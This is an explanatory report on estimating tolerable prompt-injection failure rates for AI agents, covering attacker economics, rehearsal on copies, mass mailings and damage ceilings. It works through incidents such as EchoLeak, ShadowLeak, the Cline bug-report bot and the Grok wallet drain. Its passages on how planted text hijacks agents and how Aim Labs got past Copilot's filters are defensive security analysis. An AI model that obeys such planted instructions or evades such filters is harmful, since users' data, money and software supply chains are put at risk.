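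A cheat who had to spend $3 per attempt would never start. One who spends $1 per attempt should give up after 20 failures, which gives about a 50% chance of getting the refund. At ten cents per attempt, the cheat should give up after 53 failures, which raises the chance to 62%. Raising the cost of each attempt therefore protects this bot by deterring some cheats and making others quit sooner.

Pranksters and former partners aren't after money, but they still have limited time and can still get caught, so c matters to them too.

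### Measuring robustness in attempts and dollars

Better training can make successful attacks harder even when it doesn't stop them all. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) improved on Meta SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that adaptive attacks had broken in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Meta SecAlign is trained to prefer a response that ignores an injection over one that obeys it. To preserve the model's abilities, its training also penalizes drifting too far from the original model. But the original model obeys injections, so the penalty also limits how well the new model learns to ignore them.

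SecPO changes the point of comparison. The researchers create each training example by adding an injection to a clean input, so they still have the clean version and can see how the original model would respond to it. The target for the trained model is:

response to the injected input = original model's response to the clean input

Chen and colleagues also train on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 candidate injections. An attacker with 800 attempts per task then succeeded against the resulting model on 8.8% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent work, compared with 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. They found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks without attacks.

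An ASR at 800 sets bounds on the average number of attempts per success but doesn't give the exact figure. Suppose the attacker gives up on a task after 800 failures. For every 100 tasks against the SecPO model, the attacker succeeds on 8.8 and makes about 73,000 attempts on the rest. That is about 8,300 failed attempts for each success, plus up to 800 attempts on the successful task itself. For Meta SecAlign, the total is between about 200 and 1,000 attempts per success. An attacker therefore needs at least eight times as many attempts per success against SecPO, the newer defence.

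If an attempt costs five cents, a success against the SecPO model costs between $415 and $455, compared with at most about $50 for Meta SecAlign. Someone who makes $50 per victim might have broken even before and would now lose at least $365 on each one. A thief who expects $500 from a mailbox would still make a small profit, at least until the attempts led to trouble. The difference would hardly matter to an intruder who wants a software company's source code. If the price of an attempt fell to one cent, the thief's cost would drop below $100.

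Results would be easier to use if researchers directly reported how many queries an attacker needs per success. Averaging over only the successful attacks can mislead because it leaves out the queries used in failed ones. Suppose an attacker breaks 80 of 100 targets under one defence, after an average of 100 queries each, and five of 100 under another, after an average of 50. The successful attacks alone make the second defence look half as hard to break. If the attacker also makes 800 queries against each target they fail to break, the total per success is 300 queries for the first defence and 15,250 for the second.

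A better measure divides everything the attacker spent by the number of successes. A report can also fix a budget and give the ASR within it, as the Gemini swarm study did for 25 and 320 queries. Budgets in dollars are easier to compare with what an attacker stands to gain, but they go out of date as models get cheaper, so a good report would also give the number of queries. OpenAI compared two attackers on both success and token use, testing them against a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than an ordinary GPT-5.5 instructed to attack, and it used its tokens more efficiently.

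Counting an attacker's dollars or queries doesn't measure the risk of getting caught. Five hundred queries to a model on the attacker's own computer might cost the same as five hundred e-mails to one company's assistant, but only the e-mails give the company 500 chances to notice the attack.

### Practising on a copy

Password security has long depended on the same distinction. In online guessing, an attacker types guesses into a login page, and the site can slow them down or lock the account. In offline guessing, the attacker has stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses against it on a private machine. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities. Trying them all would take more than five million years at 100 guesses a day through a login page, but 21 seconds at ten billion guesses a second, which graphics cards can reach when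 the scrambling method is fast.

An attacker can rehearse a prompt injection by opening an account with the mailbox assistant the victim uses, filling a mailbox with invented messages and seeing which planted text works. The provider might notice the experiments and close the account, but the victim can't see them. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can experiment without the provider seeing either. Chen and colleagues released the weights of their SecPO model, which helps other defenders but also lets an attacker make thousands of attempts in private.

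OpenAI's GPT-Red showed how well rehearsal can work. It attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated agent that closely matched the real one, and it could see which tools the simulation called after each attack. After refining its attacks there, it used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are in testing.

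Counting only the attempts on the live machine would have badly underestimated the work behind them. For a rehearsed attack, p is the success rate of the best text the attacker found while rehearsing, which can be high enough that the attacker hardly needs to retry.

More practice can make an attacker far more successful. In its September card, Anthropic reports testing Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios against two versions of Shade, both trained on those same scenarios. With thinking on and no injection detectors, the older version succeeded on 2.68% of attempts. The newer version, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.93% of attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios. Some requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter detects hacking-related content, but the newer Shade also beat Opus 5 itself. Anthropic considers the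 test very generous to the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the exact situation they will face.

That uncertainty is the main difference between injection and offline password guessing. A password that matches the stolen file will open the real account, but an injection that works on a copy can fail on the live agent because the user has asked for something else or the company has added a rule. Changing the model can also make a rehearsed attack fail. Anthropic ran attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 on newer models in 110 browsing scenarios. Even without injection detectors, they worked on only 2.64% of attempts with Fable 5.1 and 0.28% with Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the successes recorded for Fable 5.1 came when an older model had taken over the request.

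Keeping a deployment's details private therefore helps somewhat, but mostly against strangers. A customer can learn a lot about a support bot by using it, and a former employee may know which tools the coding agent has.

### One message, a thousand inboxes

An attacker can also make many attempts at once. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious e-mail to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If each assistant has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the sender can expect to hijack two mailboxes, or about 2,000 with a million e-mails. The second mailing costs little more than the first, so c in the break-even condition is close to zero, and almost any failure rate above zero makes the attack profitable.

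In Anthropic's description, the e-mail compromises every agent that summarises it, which is the worst case. The 0.2% success rate could mean that any given text works on two assistants in every thousand, or that two texts in every thousand work on every assistant and the rest work on none. The average is the same, but in the second case most senders fail and a few compromise every mailbox. Since the assistants often run the same model, the real pattern is probably somewhere between the two, and a sender who has tested texts beforehand can pick one that works widely.

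An attacker can get repeated attempts on the same person from one planted text. If an assistant rereads the whole inbox every morning, an old e-mail has a new chance to hijack it each day. If that chance is 0.2% a day and the outcomes are independent, a single e-mail has about a 6% chance of hijacking the assistant at least once in 30 days. An assistant avoids this if it reads each message only once or deletes the messages it has flagged.

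Someone who receives a single odd e-mail has little reason to suspect a campaign, but the mail service or the assistant's provider can see the same text arriving in a thousand accounts and block it for everyone after the first few reports. An attacker who uses a language model to reword every copy would be harder to block.

### Attempts that somebody can see

Retrying is harder when the attacker has to do it on the live system. A refund cheat leaves a trail of refused requests under a customer account. The company can limit each customer to a few requests, pass suspicious ones to an employee, and ban accounts that keep trying. With the simplified Opus 4.5 curve, a limit of three attempts would cut the cheat's chance of success from 63% to 13%.

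Such a limit works only if a new account costs something. Suppose an attempt costs ten cents in model use, one failed attempt in four leads to a ban, and a replacement account, with a new phone number and payment card, costs $10. The average attempt then costs the cheat nearly $2.50, a little more than the $2.35 it is worth. If accounts are free and need only an e-mail address, bans cost the cheat almost nothing.

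For the coding agent, getting caught might end the attack for good. If each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker shut out, and there is no other limit on retries, the chance of ever succeeding is:

p / (p + d × (1 − p))

If p is 0.2% and the company detects nothing, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If the company catches one failed attempt in 20, the attacker's chance drops to about 4%. Even weak detection helps a lot, as long as the company acts on what it finds and catches failed attempts more often than attacks succeed.

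Tests that allow a fixed number of attempts miss this benefit. When Anthropic added injection detectors to Claude Opus 5, the newer Shade's success rate per attempt fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but it still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, so the scenario count showed no improvement. If every failed attempt carried a 20% chance of getting the attacker shut out, and all scenarios were equally hard, the attacker would succeed 98% of the time without the detectors, mostly at the first attempt. With them, the attacker would succeed 53% of the time, because it would usually have to fail a few times first, and the company could see those failures.

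## How the limit on damage changes the requirement

An attacker who succeeds 53% of the time before getting shut out could ruin a software company, but the company may hardly notice if the most that attacker can gain is a $50 refund. The difference is the damage ceiling, the most damage that one attack or campaign can do. The ceiling is a worst case, so a better-behaved model makes that loss less likely but doesn't reduce its size.

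### One refund or a thousand

The refund bot's payment software rejects anything over $50, which sets the ceiling for one failure. A cheat who finds a wording that works can use it again, though, and a thousand refunds cost the company $50,000. If each success costs at most L, an attacker can manage m successes a day, and the company takes t days to stop the campaign, then:

campaign ceiling = L × m × t

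The payment software limits only L, so the company also needs a total cap, T. The campaign ceiling is then the smaller of T and L × m × t. T has to cover all customers together, because a cap per customer isn't enough if cheats can open new accounts.

Suppose the bot gets 10,000 dishonest requests a month and the company is willing to lose $1,000 a month to fraud. Without a cap on total refunds, the bot can grant at most 20 dishonest requests, so its failure rate must be 0.2% or lower. Demonstrating that would take about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. If the payment software stops automatic refunds at $1,000 a month and sends the rest to an employee, the company stays within its budget even if the bot grants every dishonest request. The failure rate still matters because cheats could use up the month's allowance in an afternoon, leaving honest customers waiting for the employee.

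Lowering the cap on each refund helps less. A $5 limit would raise the tolerable failure rate from 0.2% to 2%, the same gain as making the model ten times more reliable. It would also deter some cheaters, since an attempt with a 2% chance of success would be worth ten cents on average instead of a dollar.

If an attacker finds a text that works on every copy of a mailbox assistant, each user loses at most one mailbox, but the provider may face a million such losses at once. The provider therefore has a reason to demand a lower failure rate than any single user would.

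### Undoing the damage and noticing it

The data a model can read and the actions it can take limit how much damage an attack can do when it happens. How much of that damage is permanent depends on whether anyone can undo those actions and how soon somebody notices.

In May 2026, an attacker used a post on X to make two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer cryptocurrency out of a wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. A Bankrbot developer said 80% of the money had been returned, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. That would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000, but no bank reversed the transfer, so the owners depended on co-operation after the theft. A limit of $1,000 a day in the wallet's software would have kept the first day's loss to $1,000 even if nobody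 had returned anything.

Slow detection increased the damage at Instagram, where strangers used an AI-assisted support tool to reset the passwords of other people's accounts. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta blames separate code that failed to check the e-mail address on each request and maintains that the tool itself worked as intended. This may therefore not have been a hierarchy failure, but the loss would be calculated the same way if it had been. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. That is an average of about 460 accounts a day over 44 days.

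Two-factor authentication limited the damage throughout, because an intruder who had reset a password still couldn't log in if the owner had switched it on. For the other accounts, recovery was often too slow to undo the harm. The Decoder, citing a security blog, reports that manual review took days and that thieves had resold accounts by the time it finished.

### Why leaked data has no natural ceiling

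A company can cancel a refund or restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a stolen copy of an e-mail. The copy's value depends on who gets it. Until two companies announce a merger, a message about it is worth perhaps millions to a dishonest trader but nothing to most thieves. Limiting how many messages an assistant can read doesn't reliably limit the loss, because a single message may hold most of the value. The victim can also lose more than the thief gains. Someone might sell a medical letter for $5 and cause its subject to lose a job.

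The owner can make some leaked data useless, for example by changing a stolen password, but only after learning of the theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025. A planted e-mail could make the agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The agent would send the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against the public.

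Without a believable figure for the largest loss, an owner can't calculate a tolerable failure rate the way the refund company did. This helps explain why security people dislike failure rates that sound low. When Anthropic reported its progress in protecting browser agents, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and gave the example of an agent that forwards confidential emails to a stranger.

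### Two tests for a high ceiling

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for whether an attacker can steal data through an agent. The agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might control, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is "very much a failing grade" in web security, and advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

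Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy input, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's condition that an agent can send data out, because deleting a database or making a payment does damage even if no data leaves.

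Here is how the rule applies to the four deployments:

| Deployment | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive systems or private data | C: can change things or communicate externally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| Refund bot | Yes | Yes, the payment system | Yes, up to $50 a time |
| Mailbox assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The refund bot and the coding agent both break the Rule of Two, but a total cap of $1,000 a month would make the refund bot's ceiling on damage trivial. The rule helps identify agents whose ceiling might be high, but the owner still has to work out how high it is.

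An agent can also satisfy the rule and still be able to do serious damage. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. A purchasing agent that reads only trusted catalogues has just B and C, but it can still misread a request and order $200,000 of machine parts. A mailbox assistant that can't send anything has just A and B, but it can still tell its owner that a fake invoice is genuine. Most of the agents in the *BrowseSafe++* tests were easier to corrupt in that way than to hijack.

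Removing one property can still greatly change the required failure rate. Meta suggests, for example, letting an e-mail agent write only to trusted recipients. A stranger who hijacks that agent can't have the inbox forwarded to them, so a 2% failure rate that would otherwise be alarming may be acceptable. The restriction doesn't stop an attacker who is already a trusted recipient, such as a former partner whose address the owner never removed.

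### EchoLeak: a leak that researchers stopped in time

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The research group Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot could draw on an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. An outsider only had to send the employee an e-mail. If Copilot retrieved that e-mail while answering a later question, text planted in it could make Copilot pass sensitive information to the attacker through its answer, without the employee clicking anything.

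The attack could reach anything Copilot had retrieved or held in the conversation, but nobody is known to have lost any data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before it became public (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), and found no sign that criminals had used it. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

Copilot couldn't send e-mail by itself, and Microsoft had added a filter for injections, a filter for outside links and a list of approved web domains. Aim Labs got past all three and found a way to send data out. The most important limit would have been on what the employee's software loaded from the internet when it displayed an answer. If the software had loaded nothing that could reach an outsider, Copilot could have obeyed the attacker's e-mail every time without leaking anything. Ravia believes no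 setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

Willison observes that vendors usually repair leaks of this kind by blocking the route the data took out. This limits the possible damage, but the model may still obey planted text as often as before, and the repair lasts only until somebody finds another route. In 2026, Microsoft disclosed a separate Copilot flaw, also already fixed, that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information.

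### Cline: a bot with little to steal

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool with more than five million installations, set up a bot running Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, shows that an instruction in a report's title could make the bot run an outsider's code. The attack worked on every attempt in a copy of the project. The maintainers' software pasted the title into the bot's prompt with little to mark it as a stranger's text, so a model with a stronger instruction hierarchy might have done no better.

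The only secret the bot could reach directly was its API key for Claude. But it shared temporary storage with the program that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that program's publishing credentials also worked for the main product. An attacker who got those credentials could have sent malware to millions of developers, many of whom install updates automatically.

adnanthekhan published the flaw on February 9, 2026, after more than five weeks of unanswered reports. Cline removed the bot that day and tried to cancel its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. On February 17, somebody used the token that still worked to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that this version also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline withdrew the release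 about eight hours later, after roughly 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that its editor extensions were never affected. Both claims seem true, but the intruder's restraint limited the damage more than any safeguard did. It also isn't certain that the intruder got in through the bot. LWN's headline states this as fact, but adnanthekhan calls it only the most obvious path.

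Separate credentials for test versions, valid only for a separate package, would have reduced the maximum damage most, because a thief couldn't have used them to change the real product. Cancelling the right token on February 9 would have prevented the release eight days later.

### When harmless steps add up

Before these flaws were discovered, a reviewer could easily have passed both systems under the Rule of Two. Copilot handled untrusted e-mail and private data but apparently had no way to send data out. Cline's bot read untrusted bug reports and could run commands but apparently had no access to anything sensitive. In both cases, a neighbouring system supplied the missing property.

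*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that an action acceptable in isolation can be the last step of something the user has forbidden. Suppose an assistant can save files to a folder and share folders with contractors. A reviewer might approve each permission without noticing that together they let the assistant send a contractor any file. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, so nobody is likely to check them all. David C's advice to imagine the attacker using the model's tools directly is a good start, provided the owner also asks what those tools can reach.

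An owner who is unsure of the limit on damage should require a much lower failure rate than their best guess suggests. If there is a 95% chance that a successful attack would cost at most $1,000 and a 5% chance that an overlooked connection raises that limit to $1 million, the weighted average limit is about $51,000. An owner who plans for that average can tolerate only about a fiftieth of the failure rate that would be acceptable if the limit were $1,000.

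### What a lower ceiling costs

The limits that protect an assistant also make it less useful. Microsoft reportedly responded to EchoLeak partly by letting customers keep outside e-mail away from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information, and much of a mailbox assistant's job is handling mail from outsiders. A coding agent can run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from anything important, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

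Suppose a restriction takes up ten minutes of a mailbox owner's time every working day. At $60 an hour, that is about $2,500 a year. If a leak would cost $50,000, the restriction pays for itself only if it lowers the annual chance of a leak by at least 5 percentage points. Many owners would reasonably decide against it on those figures, though part of the risk would fall on people who write to them in confidence and who wouldn't share in the time saved.

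### Whether people read what they approve

Asking a person to confirm each risky action seems to limit the damage an agent can do without removing any of its abilities, but Meta warns that a user may confirm blindly.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test of dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the website Hyrax reports. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

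If an attacker can hijack an agent 1% of the time and every harmful command needs approval, reviewers as attentive as those testers would only reduce the rate to 0.86%, or 0.95% late in a session. The classifier would reduce it to 0.11%. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, and an attacker who could practise against the classifier might succeed much more often. Even so, the human reviewers would still approve most of the harmful commands.

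*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without making its effect clear. A user who sees only a script's name can't tell what the script will do.

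Fewer and clearer prompts might work better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone and reserving stronger warnings for actions that can't be. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which is some evidence that people pay more attention to larger decisions. But many of these users may want a different plan, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

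Users can also turn confirmation off. In July 2026, Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome read a user's e-mail and documents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw "high" by default and "critical" for anyone who had switched on "Act without asking" mode. A failure rate that an owner accepts because a person will check each action may be far too high once the user turns those checks off.

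## Working out a tolerable failure rate

The highest failure rate an owner can tolerate depends on how much money they are prepared to lose to hierarchy failures in a year.

Risk managers multiply the cost of one incident by the number they expect in a year, and call the result the annual loss expectancy. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) applies this method to AI systems, and also counts the losses that a system prevents. Running the multiplication backwards gives the tolerable failure rate:

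tolerable failure rate = accepted yearly loss / (exposures per year × loss per failure)

An exposure is an occasion on which the model could fail. For accidents, that is a conflict between instructions. For attacks, it is a campaign, meaning everything one attacker tries against one target, and the formula gives the share of campaigns that the owner can allow to succeed. A further division gives the rate for a single attempt:

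tolerable rate per attempt = tolerable rate per campaign / attempts per campaign

The second formula is an approximation for small, independent risks. If the owner can allow 10% of 15-attempt campaigns to succeed, the exact limit per attempt is 0.70%, while dividing 10% by 15 gives 0.67%. The approximation is too strict if some targets are much harder to break than others, and too lenient if attackers learn from their failures.

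### The four deployments

All the inputs in this table are invented, and they replace the ones in earlier examples:

| | Shop chatbot | Refund bot | Mailbox assistant | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposures per year | 20,000 conflicts (2% of 1,000,000 chats) | 10,000 dishonest requests | 100,000 attacked users | 100 campaigns |
| Loss per failure | $5 | $50 | $5,000 | $5 million |
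| Accepted yearly loss | $10,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Tolerable rate per exposure | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts per campaign | – | 1 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Tolerable rate per attempt | – | 1% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The shop accepts 2,000 failures a year, the refund company 100 wrong refunds, the mailbox provider ten hijacked mailboxes, and the software company one breach a century.

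The shop can probably buy a model that is good enough. In IH-Benchmark, the average model failed on about 15% of conflicts between system and user messages, but GPT-5.4 failed on about 2%. Testing a model on 30 varied conflicts without a failure would be enough to show a failure rate below 10%.

The refund company needs about 300 trials with no failures, and it should write the trials itself. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested customer-service agents against customers trying to profit from them, but it used only 100 attack conversations over ten scenarios, and the agents couldn't use tools. Its results are meant for comparing risks within the benchmark, so the company can't use them to forecast its own losses. The 1% limit also applies only if each cheat asks once. If 10,000 cheats a year each make ten attempts, the limit falls to 0.1%.

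No published result comes close to what the mailbox provider needs. In Anthropic's September tests, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of scenarios against Claude Fable 5.1, a hundred times the tolerable rate per user. If that rate applied to all 100,000 attacked users, the assistant would lose 1,000 mailboxes a year, worth $5 million. The real rate would probably be lower, because most people who send malicious e-mail are less skilled than the people who wrote those attacks, but it would have to be a hundred times lower to be tolerable.

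The software company would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show that its agent fails less than once in 10 million attempts. That is about 110 times as many attempts as the 464 participants made in the Gray Swan competition. The company can make more progress by limiting attackers' attempts and the loss from a breach. If monitoring stopped every attacker after ten attempts, the tolerable failure rate would be 1 in 100,000. If narrower credentials also kept the loss from a breach to $50,000, the tolerable rate would be 1 in 1,000, and the company could show that its agent met it with about 3,000 clean trials.

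### Which inputs matter most

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any input changes the answer tenfold. The input that matters most is therefore the one the owner knows least about:

| Deployment | Least certain input | Plausible range | Tolerable failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop chatbot | Loss per failure | $1 to $50 | 50% to 1% |
| Refund bot | Dishonest requests per year | 2,000 to 100,000 | 5% to 0.1% |
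| Mailbox assistant | Loss per mailbox | $500 to $50,000 | 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 1.5 million per message |
| Coding agent | Attempts per campaign | 100 to 100,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1 billion per attempt |

The shop can count its chats and read a sample to see how many contain a conflict, so it is mainly uncertain about the cost of a failure. The refund company knows its loss per failure exactly, because the payment software enforces it, but the number of dishonest requests could jump if somebody posted a successful one online. The failure rate would then affect the number of exposures, which the formula treats as fixed.

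The accepted loss is a choice, so no evidence can show that it's wrong. An owner who dislikes the answer can always raise the accepted loss until the current model passes, so it is better to set it before looking at the test results.

### When the inputs are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows how many campaigns a software company will face next year, so "1 in 10 million" is a guess presented as a measurement. The best evidence for this comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which estimated the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. Nine security experts made estimates for one type of attack, discussed them and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about the numbers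 of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas a count has no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They publish the figures anyway because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. They express each estimate as a range and use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together.

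The same method works for the coding agent. Suppose the owner is 90% sure of each of these ranges: 10 to 1,000 campaigns a year, 100 to 10,000 attempts per campaign, and a cost of $500,000 to $50 million per breach. The worst values give a tolerable rate of 1 in 10 billion per attempt, and the best give 1 in 10,000. But three independent guesses are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the tolerable rate runs from about 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 540 million.

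That range is wide, but even its most lenient failure rate would take more than half a million failure-free trials to demonstrate. The company therefore shouldn't rely on the model's instruction hierarchy alone, wherever in the range the tolerable rate falls.

The middle estimates also understate the expected loss. A few combinations of inputs produce very large losses, which raise the average to about 19 times the loss at the middle values. To keep its expected loss at $50,000 after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the company would need a failure rate of about 1 in 190 million.

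Owners can also work backwards from a measured rate and ask what would make it acceptable. If attackers succeed against 1% of the users they target, the mailbox provider stays within its $50,000 limit as long as they target no more than 1,000 users a year. If 5% of campaigns against the coding agent succeed, the software company can accept only one campaign every five years. Many people could say with some confidence that the company will face more than that, even though few could say whether it will face 10 campaigns a year or 1,000.

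For the shop, a model that fails on 15% of conflicts is acceptable if the average failure costs less than about $3.30. The owner could check whether it does by reading 50 failed conversations.

### Ten mailboxes a year or all of them at once

The mailbox provider accepted an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If hijackings happen independently, it can plan for about ten hijacked mailboxes in a typical year, and no more than 18 in 99 years out of 100.

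But suppose a single message works on every mailbox, and the chance that somebody finds it in any year is 1 in 10,000. If that happens, the provider loses all 100,000 mailboxes, worth $500 million. The expected loss is still $50,000 a year. An owner who looks only at expected loss can't distinguish this case from the previous one, although a $500 million loss would bankrupt most companies.

Adding customers normally makes losses more predictable, which is how insurance works. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why it doesn't help here. Let q be the yearly probability of a failure that hits everyone, S the average loss per customer in a year when it happens, and I the average loss in other years. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches:

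q × (1 − q) × (S − I)²

This variance doesn't shrink to zero, however many customers there are. For the mailbox assistant, q is 1 in 10,000, S is $5,000 and I is zero, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about $50 per user. That is a hundred times the expected loss of 50 cents. If the hijackings were independent, the standard deviation would be about 16 cents per user with 100,000 users and 5 cents with a million.

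Xu and colleagues therefore price insurance for agents using both the expected loss and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which actuaries call CVaR₉₅. CVaR₉₅ is a better guide to bad years, but it can still understate the risk of a very rare disaster. For the shared mailbox failure it is only $1 million, because nothing happens in nearly all of the worst 5% of years.

A provider needs a separate limit on the chance of a loss it couldn't survive. If it would fail after losing $20 million and wants the yearly chance of that to be below 1 in 100,000, then the yearly chance of a message that works everywhere must also be below that level. This is ten times stricter than the limit from expected loss. Alternatively, the provider could make sure it blocks any such message before it reaches 4,000 mailboxes.

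Insurance may not cover the difference. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further upstream. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which reports the interview, adds that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes widespread ones. According to the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is no more than a tenth of the mailbox provider's worst case.

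The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, has a much larger estimate of around $100 billion in direct losses from one severe AI event. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this figure is a scenario, not a forecast, and that the company gains if businesses buy more such cover.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have set tolerable failure rates for safety equipment for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. As Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, explains, engineers estimate how often a hazardous event would occur and how bad it would be, compare that with the tolerable risk, and divide the necessary reduction among the plant's protections. Each safety function then gets one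 of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only when something goes wrong, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these limits:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
| --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If the pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once a year, and the operator will accept one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown system can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 3. The tolerable-rate formula uses the same division. On this scale, the mailbox assistant's limit per user is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and the coding agent's limit per attempt is a hundred times stricter than the strictest rate in SIL 4.

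Engineers seldom rely on one device to be that reliable. Two protections that each fail once in 100 times will both fail only once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent. A software company could combine a model with an injection detector, but the detector may be a similar model with similar weaknesses. An attacker can also search for a text that gets past both.

The comparison with a valve fails here because attackers look for a model's weaknesses and exploit the ones they find, whereas a valve that sticks in cold weather doesn't make cold weather more frequent. Rausand separates random hardware failures, such as those from ageing, from systematic ones, which have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design or the way people use the system. A successful injection is more like a systematic failure, because the attacker can send the same text again.

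A draft third edition of IEC 61508, which BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* describes, requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the detailed security requirements to other standards. Of three classes of AI-related technology, the draft covers software in the first and, with extra requirements, the second. In the third, which probably includes LLMs, engineers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs the software but not to the software itself. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists the vote on the draft as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The 2010 edition applies until then.

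### As low as reasonably practicable

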